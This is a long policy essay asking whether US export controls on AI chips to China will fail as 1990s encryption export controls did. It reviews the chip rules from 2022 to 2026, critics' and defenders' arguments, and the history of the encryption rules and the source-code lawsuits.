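# Will AI chip export controls fail as 1990s encryption export controls did?

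## What the two sets of export controls covered

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed item abroad, or giving foreigners access to it, without a government licence. The United States has applied such rules to weapons since the 1930s and to civilian goods with military uses since the early Cold War. Until 2000 the government tightly restricted exports of encryption, the mathematics that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of AI chips, the processors that developers use to build and run AI models. Critics of the chip controls often argue that because the encryption controls failed, the chip controls will fail in the same way. Judging this encryption comparison requires knowing what each set of rules covered and what officials wanted it to achieve.

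### Licences, lists and agencies

A US company that wants to ship a controlled item files an application naming the item, the buyer and the intended use. Officials approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Their decision depends largely on the review policy set by the regulations, which may be a "presumption of denial", where officials are expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, or "case-by-case" review, where they start with no default answer. Changing the review policy can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods.

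The State Department keeps the munitions list, which covers items that the government treats as arms, such as tanks, missiles and, until late 1996, most encryption software. Munitions need a licence for almost every destination, the department need not consider whether foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere, and the law bars courts from reviewing the decision to put an item on the list. The Commerce Department keeps a separate list of dual-use items, meaning civilian products with military uses. Most of these can go to most countries without a licence, and the department counts foreign availability (whether the target can get a comparable product from another source) as a factor in its decisions. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, promised exporters that officials would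 consider foreign availability for AI chips too.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s, writes the dual-use regulations, processes licence applications with other departments, and investigates violations. Its main authority today is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it issue rules without the notice and public comment that most federal regulations require. BIS used this power in 2022 to put the first chip rule into effect within two weeks of releasing it. A year later, it said that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

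The regulations that now govern AI chip exports still list Executive Order 13026 among their legal authorities. President Clinton signed that order in 1996 to move civilian encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control.

US chip controls also cover chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so many are never in the United States before they are sold. BIS covers them through "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US licensing to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. For years, however, BIS did not treat foreigners' remote use of a computer as an export, although it did treat putting software online for them to download as one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the opinions on remote use that BIS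 issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

### Encryption and key length

An encryption program combines a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, to produce text that looks random. Someone without the key can try every possible key, but each bit added to the key's length doubles the time this takes. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2^16 times as many, or about 65,000 times, so a machine that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. Trying every 128-bit key is infeasible for any computer. Using a longer key slows the sender very little.

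Key length was convenient to regulate. For much of the 1990s, the strongest encryption that an American company could easily export in mass-market software used keys of roughly 40 bits.

The "crypto wars" were the political fight over encryption export controls and related policies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI, which wiretaps suspects at home, wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading or to have it include key recovery, a design that lets a government obtain the key. Software companies, cryptographers and civil-liberties groups fought them in Congress, the courts and the press. The government relaxed the export limits in steps and removed most of them in January 2000.

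### Why AI takes so many chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The largest models of 2023 took about 10^25 operations to train. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need some 800 years to train such a model, and ten thousand wired together would need about a month.

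The connections between chips matter nearly as much as the chips, because processors that share a training run have to exchange results continually, and slow links leave them idle. Running a finished model also takes compute, because the chips repeat part of the calculation for every word they produce for every user. This work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its own memory, so a chip that is mediocre for training can be good for running models.

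### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. Some weeks earlier, Nvidia and its rival AMD had announced that government letters required licences for their best chips. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met both of two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits scores exactly 4,800. Most applicants faced a presumption of denial.

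The same rule was also meant to limit China's ability to make such chips. It restricted both the help that American citizens and companies could give to certain Chinese factories and the supply of American tools and parts to them. These were factories that produce either advanced memory chips or logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better.

The controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, so a chipmaker could avoid them by lowering a chip's performance on just one. Nvidia cut the H100's link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing speed for AI work unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800.

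The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released in October 2023, closed the loophole by replacing the link-speed test with one based on "performance density", which is processing performance divided by chip area. This makes it harder to escape the controls by splitting one large processor into several small ones. According to Export Compliance Daily, the strictest category now covers any chip with a total processing performance (the old product of speed and bit length) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers chips somewhat below those thresholds, with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

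Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls below all of these thresholds. Its main chips of the period compare with the thresholds as follows.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | 400 | No | Yes |
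| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's raw processing power, but its memory is faster, which makes it much better for running models than for training them.

The 2023 revision also extended licence requirements from China and Macau to several dozen other countries that BIS considered likely transit points. The requirements now covered any company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted the chips, because BIS feared that Chinese firms would set up data centres in third countries and train models there. The rules still did not cover chips that Chinese companies rented abroad rather than bought.

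In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory, a component that every leading AI chip needs. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule and issued in the Biden administration's last days, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It would have given close allies easy terms, set quotas for most other countries and barred exports to China and other states under US arms embargoes. It would also have controlled the weights of certain AI models for the first time. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that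 it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on sales to China changed several times during 2025. In April the US government told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the H100's processing power and better memory. The government would receive 25% of the proceeds.

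The formal change came on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones or take factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States, and the applicant must list remote users connected to China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to them.

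The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule without repealing it, which left the rules for third countries unclear. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence for advanced chips in any country, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule (BIS, 2026).

Renting was the remaining gap, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (An executive order made "super intelligence" the US government's term for artificial intelligence.)

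According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's central provision requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that supplies Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

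The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American-owned companies there can still receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the transactions. The new rule finally repeals the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

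These are the main chip rules in force in early December 2026. Another rule, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates, is suspended until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

Companies have not shipped all the AI chips that the US has approved for China. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the entries carry the note "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in a single quarter, then stopped shipping them, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

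### What officials wanted from each

The encryption controls protected the US government's ability to eavesdrop. The NSA learns about foreign governments, armies and armed groups largely by reading their messages, and officials feared that all of them would get strong encryption once it was built into ordinary American software. The controls therefore had to cover nearly every country, including friendly ones. The FBI's concern was narrower and more domestic. It worried that court-ordered wiretaps would be of little use if nobody could decipher the recordings.

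The chip controls target China. In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Chinese activities it meant to hinder, including the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, military planning, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens. Because China's government deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military research, BIS did not think it could allow exports to harmless users while blocking the rest. Kendler described a broader aim, saying that the United States had been content to keep a relative advantage over its competitors in key technologies but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible".

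The size of the lead the United States seeks, and what it seeks to lead in, have changed since. By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security was writing about AI models themselves, arguing that models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons. Under the more modest test in the January 2026 rule, exports should not let China's computing capabilities exceed those of the United States or leave American customers short of chips. Ten months later, the bureau returned to a tougher line in the remote-access rule, which is in force alongside the January rule. The later rule's stated purpose is to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips at all, and it adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list of dangers.

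## The critics' argument and what they mean by failure

James A. Lewis has made the encryption comparison several times. He helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In *The End of Export Controls*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, he argues that American controls on machine tools, satellites, encryption and high-performance computer chips all backfired. He says American companies lost business because they could not sell strong encryption abroad just as the internet was taking off, and foreign companies were displacing them until the government removed the controls.

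Lewis later wrote a longer essay against the diffusion rule, which he republished on his own site as *H200* when the debate turned to selling that chip to China. In it, he adds that after the encryption restrictions ended, American firms outcompeted their foreign rivals and came to dominate internet software and services. He also says that foreign makers of satellites and encryption advertised their products as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to US arms-export regulations. He writes that AI and GPUs (the type of chip that Nvidia sells) "are no different".

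In the CSIS essay, Lewis warns that American companies often lose market share to export controls permanently, but by his own account the encryption companies won theirs back. If chips followed encryption in this respect too, Nvidia could recover much of its Chinese business once the controls ended, and the damage so far would be smaller than he suggests.

In *Crossed Wires*, an October 2025 opinion piece for the South African news site Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley writes that innovation "behaves like information: it leaks". Sidley is a columnist and professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg. In his account of the encryption controls, Netscape, Lotus and Microsoft had to sell foreigners deliberately weakened versions of their products, while European and Israeli firms built their own strong encryption and open-source programmers published code that anyone could download.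 Then courts ruled that source code was protected speech, and the government relaxed the rules. Sidley sees the same pattern in satellites and now in AI chips, where Chinese firms that used to buy from Nvidia are spending billions on their own designs.

Encryption software was information, so the remark fits it well. But all of Sidley's evidence about chips concerns Chinese companies designing replacements, and he gives no example of an American chip leaking. The security-software company Corgea has drawn the same comparison with AI models, which fit it better than chips do because a model is a file that people can copy.

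### The argument in four premises

Neither Lewis nor Sidley sets the argument out formally. Put together, their essays and the wider debate about chips yield something like this:

1. The item leaks. Buyers in the target country get it anyway, by copying, smuggling or renting it.
2. Foreigners build substitutes, and the control gives them customers and government money.
3. The exporter's own industry suffers, because it loses sales and the research that those sales would have paid for.
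4. The government gives in, having lost the support of its own companies and much of the control's effect.

All of this happened to encryption, the argument goes, and it is happening or will happen to AI chips.

Either leakage or substitution could defeat a control if it were large enough, so critics don't have to show both. But leakage makes substitution less likely, because a Chinese developer with plenty of smuggled Nvidia chips has less reason to settle for Chinese ones. Nvidia also loses little when someone smuggles its chips, because somebody bought them first. Strong evidence of smuggling therefore weakens the claim that the controls are creating Chinese rivals and depriving American companies of revenue.

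The harm to industry depends on which countries a control covers. Because the encryption rules applied almost everywhere, an American software company could lose a German customer to a Swiss competitor, and the slogan "ITAR-free" was aimed at customers like that. The chip controls mainly cut Nvidia off from China. The diffusion rule would have made the two cases much more alike by setting quotas for 120 countries, including India and Israel. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that these quotas would leave openings for Chinese suppliers. Lewis was also writing against the diffusion rule, so this part of the comparison lost much of its force when the government dropped the rule.

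The record so far is mixed on whether the government is giving in. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration opened the way for H200 sales to China after Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025. In November 2026, however, the administration tightened the rules on rented chips. Congress wants to go further. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained of smugglers, middlemen in third countries and remote access, and said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Critics of the controls cite the same leaks as a reason to abandon them.

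### Critics who do not need the encryption story

Huang is the most prominent critic of the chip controls. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he said in Taipei in May 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. He argued that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster. He does not base his case on the history of encryption controls.

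Huang made his case in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China has abundant energy, half the world's AI researchers and a huge chip industry. It can compensate for slower chips by wiring more of them together and using more electricity, and clever algorithms can make up much of the remaining gap. He expects Chinese developers to tune their models to Huawei's chips. As those models spread abroad, so will Huawei's hardware, and the United States will have conceded a market it could have won. He compares this to telecommunications, where he thinks American policy drove American companies out of most of the world. On 1 December 2026 he again used 5G as a warning, in remarks prepared for a House interview and quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

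Patel asked Huang how he could claim both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people take what they have when they can't get anything better. That explains why Huawei is selling chips, but Huang was also conceding that Chinese developers are working with something worse. He said they buy Nvidia's chips "because our chips are better", though he attributed this mainly to software that makes them easier to program. His case therefore depends on China's chips being good enough and on China being able to make enough of them. Patel doubted that China could make enough, citing estimates that it can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He argued that every additional chip helps, both to train a better model and to run more copies of it.

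Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. It took a $5.5 billion charge when the government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and the following month Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion, EconoTimes reports. Supporters of controls have interests too. Dario Amodei, who opposes selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, and Huang complained to Patel that the policy served "one company". The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes the controls, points out that Huang's view suits Nvidia. It also cites a Reuters report that the memory-chip maker Micron has been a driving force behind one of the bills to tighten the controls.

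Huang was more careful in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he did not call the controls a failure. He described export compliance as "essential to protecting national security" and asked that the United States always get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else. He was speaking as the head of a company under investigation, so he may not have changed his mind.

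Other critics reach similar conclusions with arguments that do not depend on the encryption comparison. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), published three months after the first chip rule, argued that China's dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage, and that the controls give it up. ITIF objects mainly to the lost revenue, since chipmakers need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of chips, but it supports keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects mainly that developers can now improve AI in ways that need fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese computing power, and wants to add further controls, for instance on cloud access. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*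 (2025) bases its argument on CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

### Three things "failure" can mean

Some critics say the controls fail because **the item gets through anyway**. Nobody seriously disputes that some chips do. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. But a prosecution or confession shows only that some smuggling occurs. To show that the controls have failed in this sense, a critic has to estimate how many chips Chinese companies obtain despite the rules and compare that with how many they would have bought freely. Smuggling 100,000 chips would be a disaster for a policy that kept out 200,000, but only a modest loss if the policy kept out several million.

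A second charge is that **the target reaches the same capability by another route**, with home-made chips or with models that need less computing. Customs records reveal little about this, so the evidence has to come from what Chinese factories produce, how good it is, and what developers disclose about training. Critics also have to show that the controls caused the effort. ITIF says that American restrictions have accelerated China's drive for its own chips, and it lists three Chinese state investments in the industry: 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 investment is by far the largest, which supports the critics, but their opponents say that China would have done this regardless, and the first investment came eight years before the AI chip controls.

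RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) concludes that the controls slowed China's access to the best chips and tools but did not halt its progress. Whether that counts as failure depends on how valuable the delay is, which the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) treats as the fundamental disagreement. If AI transforms military and economic power within two or three years, holding China back for that long could matter enormously. If the change takes a decade or more, China has time to catch up, and the United States may have lost a market for little benefit.

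The third charge is that **the costs exceed the benefits**, which could be true even of a control that works perfectly. The Internet Governance Project says that export controls since 2010 have cost their Chinese targets $18 billion in market value and the affected American companies $158 billion, along with 8.9% of their revenue on average. It attributes these figures to economists at the Federal Reserve. The losses are large, but the figures cover export controls in general and exclude the benefits the controls were meant to bring. A fall in Nvidia's share price is easy to compare with a fall in Huawei's, but much harder to weigh against a Chinese cyberattack that is delayed by two years or prevented, and people who agree on every number may still disagree about how to do so.

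Lewis's argument is mostly of this third sort. In the version of his later essay that CEPA published, he grants that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable. He objects only that the effect is too small to give the United States an advantage or to make up for the harm at home.

Much of the disagreement over precedents comes from confusing these charges. Lind and Mastanduno say CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says officials and analysts at the time constantly complained that it was not working, but concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Both views can be right if the Soviet Union obtained a good deal of the technology and still fell behind.

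### Lewis's exception, and the defenders' reply

Lewis supports some controls on technology. In the CSIS essay, he writes that the Biden administration's work with Japan and the Netherlands to block exports of chipmaking equipment has "set China back years". He advises selling China chips but withholding the machines that make them. ITIF agrees, arguing that the machines are easier to control than the chips.

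This large exception means that the history Lewis recounts does not show that export controls fail as a rule. In his view, they fail when the target can find or make a replacement. Chinese factories cannot yet replace the most advanced foreign machines, but chips, he says, are commodities made by the billion, and older ones will do in place of the best. That is true of the chips in phones and washing machines, but less obviously true of AI chips, which only a few companies can make and which depend on the equipment that Lewis wants to keep from China. If the equipment controls have set Chinese chipmaking back by years, a ban on American AI chips should also be harder to get around during those years. Lewis answers that the ban gives China a reason to close the gap sooner, whereas Chinese companies left to themselves would rather buy American chips.

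The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, disputes that in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). It argues that the Chinese government decided on self-sufficiency long before the controls and will not let its companies depend on American chips for longer than they must. If the United States relaxed the rules, Chinese firms would stockpile what they could and keep building replacements. On this view, the sales Huang wants to win back would not have lasted even without the controls.

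FDD replies more generally that a control can work without stopping every chip, because its purpose is to raise costs, slow China down and limit what it can build. Smuggled chips come in small, irregular batches, often at large mark-ups and without warranties, and a developer cannot easily assemble a big, uniform training cluster from them. FDD even says that the black market "proves that export controls bite". High prices suggest that buyers cannot get all the chips they want, but they do not show how many get through.

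Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, makes a similar defence in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He rejects Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking and argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. McGuire is defending the policy of an administration he served in, but his claim is about output and performance, which outsiders can check.

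Saying that a control need not be airtight sets no limit on how much smuggling would count as failure. If both smuggling and its absence show that the rules are working, no amount of smuggling could count against them. Critics make the reverse mistake when they treat each new Chinese chip or model as proof of failure without saying what China would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

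## How the United States relaxed its encryption controls, 1992 to 2000

At the start of the 1990s, most encryption was still on the munitions list. A licence took weeks or months to get and had to name the customer, but software companies that sold through resellers often did not know who their final customers were. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), blame the delay and the naming requirement for much of the trouble that businesses had with encryption. Diffie helped invent the kind of cryptography that secures internet shopping, and their history is openly hostile to the controls.

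Over the next eight years, the government dismantled most of this system by rewriting its own regulations. Congress passed no law loosening the controls, and no court permanently struck them down.

### Forty-bit exports and PGP

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on a faster way to approve exports. A product qualified if it used one of two algorithms that RSA kept as trade secrets, with a key no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted this way in about a month by trying every possible key, so such encryption was useless for business plans that had to stay secret for years.

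The NSA had reason to dislike the deal too. Its interception equipment has a fraction of a second to pick out the messages worth recording, and it cannot do this with encrypted ones. Diffie and Landau point out that if enough people had used even weak encryption, the agency's disks would have filled with messages of unknown value.

Netscape later offered a weakened browser with 40-bit keys abroad, while the American edition had 128-bit keys. The American edition was so much trouble to get that most Americans also ended up with the weak one.

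Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, had meanwhile written a program for encrypting email, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and it spread over the internet from 1991. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, but the case ended without charges or an explanation.

MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, so a foreign buyer could turn it back into a working program without much typing. Source code is the text programmers write, which a program called a compiler translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that this is why the investigation ended, though the grand jury never gave its reasons. They may be right, since a prosecutor would have had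 to explain why Zimmermann could not put on the internet what a publisher could sell in shops.

### Clipper, key recovery and the move to Commerce

In early 1993 the government proposed replacing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), its official method for protecting unclassified government data since 1977, with a stronger system called Clipper. DES used 56-bit keys, while Clipper used 80-bit keys, which take about 17 million times as much work to guess. But federal agencies would hold the key to every Clipper device, split into parts that they could combine to read the messages. The government adopted Clipper as a standard in 1994, but few chose to use it.

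Key escrow, the central idea of Clipper, soon became a condition of export, though Clipper itself was not an export control. Officials now called it "key recovery" because the term "key escrow" had a bad reputation.

In the summer of 1996 a National Research Council panel, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended that DES products "should be easily exportable". Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and many had worked in government. The Clinton administration responded on 1 October by letting companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing key recovery and submitted a business plan for doing so. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes these terms and most of the later ones.

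On 15 November 1996, Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department implemented the order with a rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December. In a memorandum from the White House (1996), Clinton justified the move by citing the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy.

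However, encryption did not become an ordinary dual-use item, because the availability of similar products abroad counted for less. In his order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), Clinton determined that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from other countries. The Commerce Secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to. The order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on encryption licences.

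Another clause stated that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information in it. This looks like the government's response to a federal judge's ruling seven months earlier that source code was speech.

Exporters had other reasons to doubt that the move would change much. The State Department's licensing staff transferred to Commerce along with the work. In the memorandum accompanying the White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996), Clinton also ordered that encryption return to the munitions list if Congress passed an export law that prevented officials from maintaining adequate controls.

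### From 56 bits to any key length

The government loosened the rules for banks first. In May 1997 the Commerce Department announced that it would approve, after a single review, products of any key length designed specifically for financial transactions. Banks could also get strong general-purpose encryption for dealings with one another if the manufacturer agreed to develop a version with key recovery.

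On 16 September 1998, more than three months before its two-year offer was due to end, the administration dropped the offer's main condition. Companies could now export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). They would use a "licence exception", which leaves an item on the control list but lets exporters ship it without a licence if they meet set conditions. Here, exporters mainly had to submit the product for a one-time government review.

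The rule that followed on 31 December allowed exports of encryption of 128 bits or more to banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). American companies could send encryption of any strength to their own subsidiaries almost anywhere. But customers in general had come to expect 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use than short ones, and Diffie and Landau call the 56-bit concession "too little, too late".

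While the administration relaxed its own rules, it tried to get other governments to tighten theirs. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 33 members, had not restricted mass-market encryption software. In December 1998 its members agreed to leave mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits uncontrolled and to review exports of stronger ones. If every member had applied these terms strictly, foreign companies would have faced limits much like those on their American competitors. But members license exports at their own discretion, and some, such as Denmark, had no encryption controls.

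The largest change came on 16 September 1999, exactly a year after the 56-bit concession. The administration announced in the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) that companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government customers under a licence exception. They still had to submit the product for a technical review. "Retail" products could go to foreign governments as well. Both rules excluded seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, which Computerworld New Zealand's *US relaxes encryption controls* (1999) lists as Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Sudan, North Korea and Cuba.

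At the same time, Clinton proposed a bill that would have funded an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption. The House of Representatives was considering a different bill, the SAFE Act, which had 258 co-sponsors and would have loosened the export controls by law. Two of the five committees that handled the SAFE Act had produced versions that kept strict controls, and the House never voted on any version. Because the administration changed the regulations itself, it kept the power to change them back.

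Companies, privacy groups and internet campaigners objected to the first draft of the new rules. The Bureau of Export Administration revised it and published *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) on 14 January, about a month late. The "retail" category now included products sold by mail order, telephone or internet, as long as they sold widely and the maker did not customise them for each buyer. The bureau had 30 days to review a retail product, after which the exporter could start shipping if it had heard nothing. Under the old system, the exporter had to wait for a reply. People who published source code on the internet for anyone to use only had to notify the bureau.

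In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption export controls among its members and certain close trading partners. The Clinton administration followed on 17 July, announcing in *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (White House, 2000) that American companies could export any encryption product to any customer, including a government, in the fifteen EU countries and eight others: Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. Companies still had to submit products for review but no longer had to wait 30 days before shipping. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put these changes into regulation on 19 October.

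### Three lawsuits over source code

Two federal appeals courts ruled that source code was protected speech. Steven Boykey Sidley writes that the government relaxed its rules after courts ruled this way, but one of the two rulings lasted less than five months and the other came after the January 2000 rules.

Phil Karn, an engineer, brought the simplest of the three cases. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains source code for several strong encryption methods. The department told him the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

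Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the ban on court review of the munitions list extended to the department's decision about the disk. He could still consider whether the restriction violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, and he assumed for the sake of argument that this protection covered source code. But he found that the government was controlling the disk because of what it could do rather than because of any ideas in it. That finding called for a fairly lenient test, which allows a restriction that serves an important government interest without limiting speech more than necessary.

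Karn made the strongest practical argument against the encryption controls in court, that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it.

Karn appealed, but Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department before the appeals court had ruled. In January 1997 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent the case, *Karn v. Department of State*, back to the lower court to consider the new rules. The Commerce Department also refused Karn a licence, and a new judge ordered a hearing on whether the disk was any more useful than the printed code for making a working encryption program. After the January 2000 rules made the code exportable, Karn let the court dismiss the case. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he had not won,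 but that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

Daniel Bernstein came closest to defeating the controls. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to show that the rules were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short string of fixed length, and Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption program. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish his source code, his paper about it, or instructions in plain English. It stopped requiring a licence for the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

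Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in San Francisco, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing rules were unconstitutional. After encryption licensing moved to the Commerce Department, Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Patel ordered the government on 25 August 1997 not to enforce them against Bernstein or others who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended the order two weeks later while the government appealed.

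On 6 May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring them to get a licence before publishing it was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts almost never allow.

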